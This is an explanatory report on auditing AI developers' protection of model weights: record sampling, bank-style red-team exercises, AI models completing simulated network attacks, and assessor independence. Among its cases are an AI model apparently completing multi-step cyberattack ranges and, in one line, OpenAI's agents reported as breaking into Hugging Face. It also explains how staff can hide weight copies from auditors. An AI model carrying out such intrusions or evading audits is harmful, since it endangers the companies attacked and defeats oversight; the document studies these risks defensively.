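Marlow granted or renewed access to the weights 400 times between January and June. A computer can compare all 400 grants with the list of approved names. Judging whether the written reason for each grant was a good one is hard for a computer, so assessors usually read a sample of the reasons.

Suppose that a share p of the grants breaks the rule. One grant picked at random is then acceptable with probability 1 − p, and n grants are all acceptable with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one bad grant is therefore:

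1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5 per cent of the grants are bad, a sample of 25 has about a 72 per cent chance of including one. A sample of 59 raises the chance to about 95 per cent. Detecting rarer faults requires much larger samples.

| Share of grants that break the rule | Sample of 25 | Sample of 59 | Sample of 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 40% | 70% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 22% | 45% | 95% |

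(The formula assumes a list much longer than the sample. On a short list the true chances are somewhat higher.)

An assessor who finds no bad grants among 59 may still have missed some, but would very probably have found one if 5 per cent or more had been bad. This is reasonable assurance for a control where a few mistakes do little damage, such as yearly staff training, but poor assurance for access to weights, where one bad grant may be enough for a theft. If exactly one of Marlow's 400 grants is bad, a sample of 59 has only about a 15 per cent chance of including it.

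For the weights, an assessor should probably read all 400 approvals, which might take a few days. If that is too many, it makes sense to check every grant to contractors, administrators and service accounts, and to sample the rest. NIST's guide allows this, since comprehensive coverage includes specific items the assessor considers particularly important. But it doesn't require a particular number, and an assessor who reads 25 approvals and one who reads all 400 may both report that they "tested a sample of access grants". If the report states how many approvals were read and how they were selected, readers can work out what the sample could have missed.

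### What a sample cannot find

The formula applies only to grants on the list. If the backup system keeps its own permissions and nobody has added them to the list of 400, the assessor has no chance of finding a bad grant there, however many records they read. Building the list from several independent sources helps, as the Cloud Security Alliance recommends for models. The storage system, the key system and the cloud provider's records should all give the same names.

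Staff can also defeat sampling by deliberately concealing problems. If they know which records the assessor will choose, they can tidy them up first, and an administrator can remove an account before the assessor arrives and restore it afterwards. The assessor can make this harder by choosing the sample without notice and by taking the change history from a system that the administrators under review cannot edit. At the second of the four levels of assurance described by Brundage and colleagues, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence but still assume that the areas they sampled are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

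### When a finding goes out of date

A training cluster can change a lot in a week. Engineers add machines, start jobs under new service accounts, save checkpoints and loosen permissions to fix urgent problems. Marlow's assessor might finish on 30 June, and on 8 July the company might copy its weights to a new cluster with forty new service accounts. The findings would still be accurate for June, but they would not cover the new cluster, which holds a complete copy of the weights.

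Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest stating the conditions each conclusion depends on, so that it lapses automatically when one stops being true. If Marlow's finding had depended on there being no new store of weights and no change to who approves access, it would have lapsed on 8 July, when the copy was made.

They would also match the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Slow-moving matters such as governance would get a thorough review once or twice a year, a release or serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the fastest-changing parts. They class a company's "security posture" as slow-moving. That seems right for its policies and security team, but software should continuously monitor permissions on a busy cluster.

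NIST has done some of the groundwork for this. A series of its reports on automated assessment, which NIST lists among its resources for this stage, divides controls into their determination statements and looks for defects that a computer can test for. For the weights, one such defect would be an account that can open a weight file but is not on the approved list. Marlow could run that check every hour. A useful monitoring system would also record:

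- each new copy of the weights, and where it is
- each change in who can read them, with the name of the approver
- each time a person or program opens a file, and what they did with it
- changes to the limit on outgoing data
- any gap in the logs, or change to what they record.

An assessor could then examine the whole period instead of reconstructing it from a sample. Two assessors with the same data and the same definition of a defect should also get the same result, which is rarely true of interviews. But the software covers only the systems Marlow has connected to it, and an administrator who can alter the records can hide a theft. The assessor therefore has to test the monitoring too, for example by having someone create an unapproved account without warning and timing how long Marlow takes to notice.

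## What simulated attacks can and cannot show

An assessor can check every permission on the system that stores a model's weights and still miss a way in, because attackers combine small faults in systems that different teams look after. A forgotten test server, a reused password and a service account with too much access may each look minor alone. In a simulated attack, authorised testers look for such combinations and try to use them to break in.

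### Penetration tests, red-team exercises and bug bounties

In a penetration test, the company usually names a system and the testers look for as many weaknesses in it as they can. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a guide to testing financial companies, calls such tests detailed and useful but notes that they do not cover a full attack on a whole organisation. A red-team exercise simulates such an attack by giving the testers a goal, such as copying a particular file, and letting them try any permitted route to it. In a bug bounty, the company invites outsiders to report flaws and pays for the valid ones.

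| | Penetration test | Red-team exercise | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | The company, usually by naming a system | The company, sometimes with a regulator, by naming something to reach | Each participant, within the company's published rules |
| What the defenders know | Usually that a test is under way | Nothing, apart from a small group that manages the exercise | That anybody may be looking at any time |
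| What is off limits | Systems outside the agreed list | Harm to live services, and acts such as bribery or threats | Usually customers' data and anything that interrupts service |
| What the report contains | A list of weaknesses and suggested repairs | The routes the testers tried, how far they got and what the defenders noticed | One flaw at a time |

A bug bounty that produces few reports is weak evidence of good security, because the company cannot tell how many skilled people looked for flaws. Most participants also see only the systems exposed to the internet, which should not include a training cluster.

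AI developers often use "red teaming" to mean trying to make a model misbehave, which does not test the company's network.

### How regulators test banks

Financial regulators have the most developed rules for red-team exercises. British regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. They can ask a bank to take part as part of routine supervision or after an incident, and banks can also volunteer.

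The European Union's equivalent is TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank (ECB) and national central banks introduced in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act now requires significant banks to undergo this kind of test at least every three years (A&O Shearman, *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA*, 2025). TIBER-EU is guidance on how to run the tests, and the ECB allows companies outside finance to use it too.

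A CBEST assessment takes about 9 to 12 months. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* allows roughly six weeks for setting up, ten for threat intelligence, fourteen for the attack and four for closing.

The regulator first names the services to test, choosing ones whose failure could harm clients or the financial system. The bank proposes which computer systems behind those services to include, with reasons, and the two sides agree what the testers should try to do, such as steal data or stop a service. The bank then hires two accredited companies, one to gather intelligence and one to attack. Only a small control group inside the bank knows about the exercise. A developer under similar rules would find it much harder to leave its training cluster out of scope, because it would not choose the scope alone.

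The first company, which provides the threat intelligence, studies the bank as an attacker would, looking for exposed servers and leaked information, and works out who might want to attack it. It uses what it finds to write fictional scenarios based on real attacks. TIBER-EU requires at least three scenarios, which together must cover stealing information, corrupting data and interrupting a service. One of the three can involve methods that nobody has yet seen in use.

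The testers attack the bank's live systems unless there is a legal or ethical reason not to. TIBER-EU requires the attack to last at least 12 weeks. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a login or information about the internal network, so they can test the next stage in the time available. The control group can also stop the exercise if it threatens to cause damage.

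Under TIBER-EU, the testers write a report on which routes worked, which failed, what leg-ups they had and why the successful attacks were possible. The defenders, who by now know about the exercise, write their own report on what they detected, with supporting log entries. The two sides then replay the attack together. In CBEST, the testers also give an opinion on what they could have achieved with more time and resources.

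The bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses, and the regulator comments on it and monitors the repairs for six to twelve months or longer. Regulators also publish anonymised lessons from groups of tests, most recently in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025).

Neither scheme has a pass mark. When a TIBER-EU test ends, an official signs an attestation that the test met the framework's requirements, so authorities in other countries can accept the test without repeating it. The attestation covers how the companies ran the test, not how secure the bank is. Two competent teams would therefore go through the same stages but could easily find different weaknesses.

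CBEST also requires testers to tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has kept vulnerable systems out of scope, warned its security staff about the test, or pressured the testers to report a good outcome.

### What a failed attack is worth

Testers who copy a developer's weights have found a weakness that a more capable attacker could presumably use too. If they fail, the defences may be good, but the testers may also have been unlucky, short of time or not skilled enough, so their failure is poor evidence that the defences would stop an attacker with more luck, time and skill.

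Simulated attackers also often succeed. A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* said 469 tactics succeeded across 13 CBEST tests, or about 36 per test. Many of those tactics may have been single steps rather than complete attacks, but each gave a bank something specific to fix.

Failed attempts are weak evidence even about attackers no better than the testers. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another. By the same formula as for samples of records, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. If p were so high that this probability fell below 5 per cent, a run of k failures would be surprising. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with the results, called the 95 per cent upper bound, is therefore:

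1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Failed attempts | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of the true success rate. After three failed attacks, the true rate could be close to zero or it could be 60 per cent, and the tests cannot show which. Even after ten failures, it could be 26 per cent, and an attacker with that success rate who tried five times would have a 78 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

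Lowering the bound to 5 per cent takes 59 failures in a row. A company that tested three scenarios every three years would need nearly sixty years to collect them.

### Why real exercises prove less than that

The attempts in a real exercise are rarely independent. The same team attacks the same network within a few months, and the Bank of England lets testers combine steps that several scenarios share. If three scenarios begin with the same fraudulent email and a filter stops it, the result is closer to one failed attempt than to three, and the upper bound on the attackers' success rate after one failure is 95 per cent.

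Testers also have limited time. Both central banks acknowledge that real attackers may spend months preparing and don't face the testers' legal and ethical limits. A theft can take longer than the whole exercise, as in an example with Marlow, the fictional developer from earlier sections.

Marlow hires a red team for fourteen weeks and asks it to copy a dummy file of two terabytes, the size of the real weights, to a server outside the company. The testers spend five weeks trying to get in and fail. Marlow then gives them a researcher's account, and they reach the file a week later. Marlow limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, so copying the whole file would take about six months. The testers copy about 30 per cent of it in the remaining eight weeks, without anyone noticing.

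Marlow could truthfully announce that a professional team had failed to steal its weights. One assessor might agree, because the testers needed help to get in and didn't finish copying the weights. Another might count the exercise as a successful theft, because a real thief could have bought or stolen a researcher's password and then waited another four months for the copying to finish. The two assessors would be more likely to agree if Marlow had set a time limit for detection in advance.

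Some kinds of attack are largely missing from these exercises. TIBER-EU contracts forbid testers to bribe, threaten or blackmail employees. Under CBEST, physical attacks may be out of scope. TIBER-EU lets testers enter a building or plant a device if the company formally consents, but this is very different from altering a chip before it reaches the data centre. A developer could therefore do well in a red-team exercise that barely tested three of RAND's nine categories of attack, those involving staff, buildings and suppliers.

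Testers can partly make up for this by starting from inside. In CBEST they must always consider scenarios with a malicious insider or a compromised supplier, and the bank being tested can give them the kind of account and laptop an employee has. The Bank of England values these scenarios because companies often concentrate their defences at the edge of the network. The scenarios are a good test of what a bribed engineer could take, but they don't test how hard it would be to bribe one.

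### Whether anyone can test protection against the most capable states

A red team of a few people with three months cannot imitate the attackers that the SL5 draft is meant to stop, who could spend up to $1 billion. The banks' method may also steer testers away from such attackers, because the Bank of England wants scenarios to focus on what is probable rather than what is theoretically possible. A state's highest-priority operations are rare, and there may be few public examples to base a scenario on.

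Government testers could simulate real attacks more closely. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND, 2025) recommends that US agencies offer penetration tests and red-team exercises to AI developers. Under the strictest arrangement it outlines, which would need a new law, government penetration testing would be one way to check that high-risk developers comply.

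The main advantage of government teams is that some know from classified reports how Chinese and Russian operations work and can copy their methods. These teams also have experience with isolated classified networks, which are closer to the design in the SL5 draft than an ordinary company network is.

Government teams can also take longer than commercial ones. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) once spent eight months on an exercise against a federal agency, including nearly 200 days testing its defences. Mitch and colleagues looked at several commercial providers' websites and found that exercises typically last two to three months.

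Government testing faces serious obstacles. US government red teams are understaffed and in heavy demand, and CISA's teams lost staff in early 2025. Developers may not want officials inside their networks. Officials could see trade secrets and customers' data, disrupt the company's work or find weaknesses that lead to closer regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team" exercise, in which government testers work openly with the company's defenders. This would build trust and probably lead to quick repairs, but it would not show whether the defenders could spot an unexpected attack.

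There is also no agreed way to test whether a developer's weights can be stolen. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's security levels 2 to 4 with five widely used standards and guides. They found no detailed standard for some important measures, including automated attempts to extract the weights and periodic attempts by an assessment team to break in and take them. A government team and a commercial team could therefore run very different tests and both report that they had tried to steal a developer's weights.

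Even an eight-month government exercise would fall far short of a billion-dollar operation, so nobody can fully test protection against the most capable states. Testers can check parts of that protection by assuming that the attacker has already succeeded elsewhere. They could start with an administrator's account and full knowledge of the network, and try to get a dummy weight file past the last barrier. They would not need years of preparation, because the developer would have given them the access and knowledge that a state might take years to obtain.

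If a red team got the file out, the barrier would not stop a state. If the team failed, the developer would have some evidence that the barrier resists the methods the team tried, but none about methods that only a real attacker knows. A claim to meet SL5 will therefore always depend partly on the system's design and on expert judgement, and an assessor should say so rather than present a red-team report as proof.

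### How AI changes the value of an old test

AI models can now carry out some long attacks without a person guiding each step. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, represents a corporate network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. The other, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial control system, and a complete attack takes seven steps.

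An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In May 2026, AISI reported that a later version had completed it in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

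Six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, so the difference between the two versions of Mythos could be partly luck. The longer trend is much clearer. Before April 2025, no model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks, which test single skills, but Mythos Preview succeeds at 73 per cent of them.

Real companies may also be harder to attack than the ranges. AISI cautioned that its evidence does not show how models would perform against "defended enterprise systems", as quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. A model that sets off alarms at every step might still succeed on a range but fail against a security team that responds to them.

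AISI's success counts suggest how an attacker's costs are changing, although they do not include a price. A criminal group used to need a skilled person for about half a working week to attempt something like The Last Ones. With a suitable model, it could start several attempts at once and pay only for computing. Not every criminal can do this yet, because developers restrict their most capable models. But these results are five months old, and OpenAI has since rated a newer model, Astra, as Critical for cyber capability.

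Suppose that Marlow's red team did its work in October 2025. Any route the testers found is still a weakness unless Marlow has repaired it, but their failed attempts are now much weaker evidence of security. If they abandoned a route because the remaining steps would have taken a specialist three weeks, a less skilled attacker with a capable model might now finish it in much less time. The testers' opinion on what they could have done with more time is therefore the best place for a new assessor to start, because it covers attacks that would have taken too long a year ago but may now be quick.

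Tests under TIBER-EU are normally three years apart, which is probably too long for an AI developer. A finding that an attack failed could have an expiry condition, like those Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings. For example, it could expire when attackers can obtain a model that is clearly better at hacking than the tools the testers used.

Testing is also getting cheaper. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several frontier models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems. A developer could run a similar search every month and keep its human red team for attacks that need imagination or contact with staff.

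A developer should be careful about treating repeated attacks as independent tests. If one model attacked its network 100 times without success, the calculated upper bound on the success rate would be about 3 per cent. But the same model would probably miss the same weaknesses in every run, and a person or a different model might get in on the first attempt. Ten attempts by different teams with different tools could be better evidence.

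## Access, payment and the strength of an assessor's conclusion

An assessor who checks permissions, reads logs or plans a simulated attack needs details of the developer's defences that a thief would also want. The developer decides how much of this to show the assessor, and usually also chooses and pays them. Outsiders need to know about these arrangements to judge how far to trust the assessor's conclusion.

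### Why holding the evidence is dangerous

By the end of an assessment of Marlow, the fictional developer from earlier sections, the assessor would hold many details of Marlow's defences that are too dangerous to publish. A thief targeting Marlow could save months of work by breaking into the assessor's files. Many assessors are small organisations that cannot spend as much on security as a developer does, and one that works for several developers holds details of all their weaknesses in one place.

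Leaks through outsiders with approved access have already happened. Hurel and colleagues cite Meta, which gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. They also describe an August 2025 theft of tokens, which work much like passwords, from a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer records. The thieves used the tokens to copy large volumes of data without breaking into each company separately. An assessor's software for monitoring a developer would need similar tokens.

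Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of each kind of access as low, medium or high, and describe these ratings as indicative. They based them on published research, reported incidents and three workshops, and consulted 39 experts in all. Google supported the work. Their advice concerns outsiders who test closed models, so a security assessor has to adapt it.

Three of the high ratings apply directly to security assessments. Access to the machines that run a model carries a high risk that credentials will be stolen and that access will continue after it should have ended, because this kind of access is the hardest to detect and withdraw. Test results carry a high risk of accidental exposure. An assessor examining a training cluster would usually need this access and produce such results. Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access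 overall, but a security assessor can nearly always do without it by using a dummy weight file.

### Ways to show evidence without handing it over

An assessor can read the most sensitive documents at the developer's offices, on a computer that the developer owns and monitors, and take away only notes that both sides have checked. Companies do something similar before a merger, when a small "clean team" studies a rival's secrets and stays out of decisions that those secrets could influence.

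Monitoring the computer could let Marlow's security team see which approval records the assessor opens, guess which ones the assessor will open next, and tidy them up. Brundage and colleagues want testing environments that stop the company from observing the tests. A reasonable compromise would be for a few people outside the teams under review to keep the monitoring records, much as a small control group manages a simulated attack on a bank.

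An assessment team can divide its work, with one assessor examining the network and another the vetting of staff, so that neither could reveal all of the company's security controls. However, an assessor who sees only one part of a company may miss an attack route that combines small faults in several parts. At least one person, probably the lead assessor, should see everything, and could do so on site.

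**Least privilege and time limits.** An assessor who needs to check permissions can use an account that can read settings but can't change them or open the weight files. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, regular searches for unused accounts and a checklist for ending access.

Time limits protect the developer but can weaken the assessment. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It received four and reduced the scope of its work. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio was testing a model, but a security assessor with four days to examine a training cluster would also have to leave things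 out. A contract should therefore set a minimum period of access as well as an end date.

**Checking the assessor's own security.** Hurel and colleagues suggest that contracts require a check of the assessor's security before access begins, screening of its staff, and destruction of the data afterwards. A developer might accept a SOC 2 report on the assessor, but should make sure that it covers the computers that hold clients' documents.

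Brundage and colleagues would let the company write the public summary of the assessor's report if the assessor attests that the summary is fair. They would send disputes over redactions to arbitration, and they want reports to record what the assessor did not examine and whether the company refused access to it.

Companies need a chance to correct mistakes and remove secrets before publication, but they could also use it to soften criticism. Anthropic was able to review and edit METR's summary of its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, and METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. To its credit, METR disclosed the arrangement. Readers would learn more if assessors also said what kinds of changes the company requested, such as "removed two server names" or "disputed the severity of one finding".

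A developer may still refuse to show something. Brundage and colleagues think that if the company has no good reason, assessors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. Marlow would then gain nothing by withholding the access logs for its backup system, because the assessor would report that Marlow had not shown the backups to be secure. The assessor can do this only if it knows the backup system exists.

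### When the developer chooses and pays

A developer that hires its own assessor can influence the result without asking for anything improper. It can choose a firm known for generous judgements, or agree a scope that avoids its weakest systems. Its staff also brief the assessor on which systems matter. Even an honest assessor who hopes for another contract may decide a borderline finding in the developer's favour.

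The standard warning about assessors' financial ties to their clients is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the American energy company Enron. According to Brundage and colleagues, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The consulting meant that Andersen was auditing work it had helped to design, and the firm's internal incentives favoured keeping clients satisfied. Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal that also put Andersen out of business.

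The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which reduced some conflicts between consulting and auditing and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. But companies still pay their own auditors, and PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found careless work and too much box-ticking.

A security firm could easily end up in Andersen's position. Suppose a firm designs Marlow's login system for $2 million and then assesses Marlow's security for $200,000. To write a critical report, the firm would have to admit faults in its own design and risk losing the larger contract.

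Brundage and colleagues recommend that fees never depend on the result, that lead auditors own no shares in the company, and that people wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. They also recommend that auditors avoid depending on one client. In other fields, the usual warning level is 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees coming from a single client. This would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. An assessor that earned all its fees equally from five developers would get 20 per cent from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that a higher limit may be necessary.

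The more thorough solution is for somebody else to pay. The money could come from insurers, large customers, a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the industry. Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate findings, since they lose money if an assessor misses a serious risk. But they may care less about the theft of model weights if their policies don't cover the resulting harm. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of the year, but they did not recommend a particular funding model because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

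### The disputes of 2026

Payment became a public issue in September, when Anthropic announced its first "embedded evaluator", the consulting company Accenture. The evaluators come from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and are to have access comparable to an employee's. CNBC (2026) describes their job as testing safeguards and assessing whether models will behave in line with human values, so the work is not primarily a review of Anthropic's defences against theft.

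Tom's Guide reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess, a condition Accenture would probably not meet.

Anthropic said it would fund Accenture directly "given the importance and urgency of this work", and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report. When NPR asked both companies for comment, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture referred to press releases that do not address the possible conflict of interest.

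The comparison with Andersen is fair as far as the two sources of income go. It would be stronger if Accenture had helped design the safeguards it will test, but neither NPR nor Tom's Guide reports that it did. Some of the letter's signatories may want this kind of work themselves, which is a reason to read the letter carefully, but the rule it proposes is close to the one financial auditors adopted after Enron.

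METR has gone further than most assessors in avoiding developers' money. It said it accepted no payment from OpenAI for its report on how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It can afford this because it has other funding. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months, according to CNBC, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

METR still depends on developers in other ways, because even an assessor that takes no fee can lose its access after a critical report. It has disclosed that its work with unreleased models, and its use of AI products without paying for all the computing, give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with AI company employees.

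In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni added that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to embedding external assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

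The public statements don't show which account is right. Both could describe the same act, because an employee who sends an evaluator a confidential document is both handling sensitive information and communicating with an evaluator. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs will tell an assessor less. An engineer at Marlow who knows about a forgotten copy of the weights may be the only person who can tell the assessor about it. Before interviews begin, the developer should tell its staff in writing what they may share and how, and promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

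### Four levels of assurance

People often expect more from an audit than the auditor has promised. Financial auditors, for example, offer only reasonable assurance, but many members of the public think an audit guarantees that there has been no fraud. Brundage and colleagues devised AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that auditors of AI developers would state how much confidence each audit can support.

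An AAL describes the audit rather than the company, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's security is terrible. The scale is also separate from RAND's security levels, so a complete statement would need to give both, such as "SL3 protection for the weights, assessed at AAL-2".

| Level | Time and access | Scope | Reliance on the company's statements | Resistance to deception |
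|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model through its API, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | One AI system and the decisions about it | Heavy | Very little; intentional concealment would probably succeed |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; internal records, samples of logs, interviews across the company | One or more systems, and company practice more broadly | Statements help to guide the work, but conclusions rest mainly on direct evidence | Finds carelessness and selective evidence; assumes no active deception |
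| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | All the company's activities | Low; auditors check every important point directly | Finds most concealment, but not highly sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; adds records that reveal tampering, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The whole company, including its computing hardware | Almost none | Designed to find deliberate deception by a determined, well-funded company |

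Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

They are less consistent about which levels are feasible. In their summary, they say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, but later they call AAL-3 at least "very difficult" and only AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

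AAL-1 is a weak starting point for assessing security. Auditors mostly get access to the model through the same kind of interface that customers use, which reveals almost nothing about who can copy the weights. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which failures of basic security controls are listed as detectable. A developer that announces an AAL-1 audit may therefore have had its model reviewed carefully but its defences hardly examined.

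The independence requirements also get stricter at each level. AAL-2 calls for auditors with several sources of income, waiting periods for staff who move between auditor and developer, and published terms of engagement. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture could not qualify for AAL-3 while Anthropic pays for it, however much access the evaluators have.

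Brundage and colleagues describe their proposed levels as preliminary sketches. The boundaries are loose enough that if two auditors each read some internal records and interviewed a dozen people over ten weeks, one might call the work AAL-1 and the other AAL-2. Some of the people behind the proposal also have a stake in more auditing because they work for organisations that assess or insure AI companies. Brundage founded a non-profit, AVERI, to promote independent audits. Its funders include an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI developers, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

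### One security claim at each level

Marlow claims that no copy of its weights exists outside four listed stores. The claim is false because two more copies exist. An engineer made one for an experiment and forgot about it. A manager is hiding the other, which a secret project uses every day.

At AAL-1, the assessor reads Marlow's inventory, interviews the head of security and obtains a signed statement that the inventory is complete. The assessor finds neither copy this way, but can truthfully write that the inventory lists four stores and that the people interviewed knew of no others.

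An AAL-2 assessor searches a sample of Marlow's clusters, compares the inventory with logs, and interviews engineers as well as managers. The assessor will probably find the forgotten copy if it is on a sampled cluster or if the engineer remembers it. The manager can keep the hidden copy out of the search by leaving its cluster off the list the assessor samples from. The assessor should therefore state in the conclusion how many clusters the search covered and who supplied the list.

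At AAL-3, the assessors can enter any system and have time to search them all, so they should find the forgotten copy. They also compare how much Marlow's chips are used with the jobs Marlow has reported. The secret project uses chips every day, and this unexplained use could lead the assessors to the hidden copy. But if the manager had altered the monitoring system, the figures might appear to match.

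AAL-4 is meant to close that gap with several checks that the manager would have to evade all at once. Several teams work independently, inspect sites without warning and reward employees who report hidden computing. The records come from hardware and software designed to reveal tampering.

Even AAL-4 would not prove Marlow's claim for all time. Brundage and colleagues warn that somebody could carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which would be hard to detect and could have enormous consequences. If this happened before monitoring began, there might be no record of it. Marlow could make the claim easier to check by limiting it to copies made since a given date on hardware that it owns or rents.

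Four competent assessors could examine the same false claim and report different findings because they worked at different levels. A reader who sees only "no undisclosed copies found" cannot tell at which level the assessor worked.

### Who would vouch for the assessors

A developer can currently hire almost anyone to assess the security of its AI systems. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation scheme with a basic qualification in AI, audit methods and ethics, and further endorsements in subjects such as information security. Organisations could earn accreditation by having qualified staff and procedures for checking quality. People without accreditation could still do narrow technical jobs under supervision.

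They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This would be a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. To keep it independent, they would give it several sources of funding and many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and let more than one government appoint and remove board members. California has taken a step towards this with a law that creates a state registry of AI auditors.

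Among other inspection methods, they suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would directly test whether two competent assessors reach the same conclusion, which nobody has yet done for AI developers' security. But it would be expensive and expose the developer's secrets to more people. An inspector could start with a single claim, such as Marlow's list of weight stores, instead of repeating the whole audit.

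Accreditation could at first shrink the already small supply of assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety assessment. Most of them test models. There are many more conventional security auditors, but few have examined protections for model weights.

An assessment against RAND's higher security levels requires people who understand both how a training cluster works and how an intelligence service would attack it. Engineers who understand training clusters mostly work for developers, cloud companies and chipmakers, while people who know how intelligence services attack mostly learn it in government. The US government's red teams are already short of staff. Even the SL5 Task Force relies partly on security engineers from the developers that would have to meet its standard.

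Strict independence rules would exclude many of the best-qualified people. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of critical systems, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they assess. Former employees of a private company may also own shares in it that they cannot sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would let such people work as subcontractors on specific technical questions, with their interests disclosed, while someone without shares in the company leads the audit.

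For Marlow, the team might be an independent lead assessor, a former cluster engineer from another developer and a former government attacker. The lead must know enough to challenge both specialists, or the engineer's opinion will in effect become the audit's conclusion. If Marlow hires a penetration-testing firm under a separate contract, the lead also needs to see the firm's full findings. Otherwise the lead and the firm may each assume the other has checked something, such as whether an attacker could corrupt the training data.

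Good assessors may also turn down the riskiest work, because a developer whose business suffered after a critical report could sue a small assessment firm. Brundage and colleagues favour legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, but warn against a rule so broad that nobody is liable when an audit fails.

### What an internal audit team can add

Some companies have internal auditors, employees who check controls but do not work for the teams that run them. Brundage and colleagues consider internal auditors alone not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. The company employs the auditors and can decide what they examine.

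Internal auditors can still improve an outside assessment. They are there all year, so they can notice a new cluster the week it opens and check months later whether engineers made the repairs they promised. They can also read sensitive records without taking them outside the company, and may know about old systems that don't appear in any diagram.

An outside assessor can use internal auditors' work after testing it. Suppose that Marlow's internal auditors have judged the reasons for all 400 grants of access to the weights. The assessor picks 59 at random, without notice, and judges them independently. If the assessor agrees with the auditors on all 59, the auditors have probably judged fewer than 5 per cent of the grants differently from how the assessor would have. The assessor can then spend more time on service accounts and backups.

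Internal auditors should report to the board, because they will find it hard to say that the head of security has failed if that person sets their pay. An outside assessor should ask to see every internal finding that management rejected or postponed during the past year, with the reasons. This is quick to do, and it shows which risks the company knew about and chose not to address.

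## What AI developers have had reviewed, and what they have published

Security findings that a developer's managers rejected or postponed rarely become public, so outsiders have to judge its security from certificates, published policies, announcements about assessors and accounts of what went wrong. The public record is unusually full for OpenAI, which let several outside groups work in its offices in 2026. Those groups mostly studied how OpenAI's models behave and how well the company monitors them, which overlaps only partly with protecting model weights from theft.

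### Why a missing report proves little

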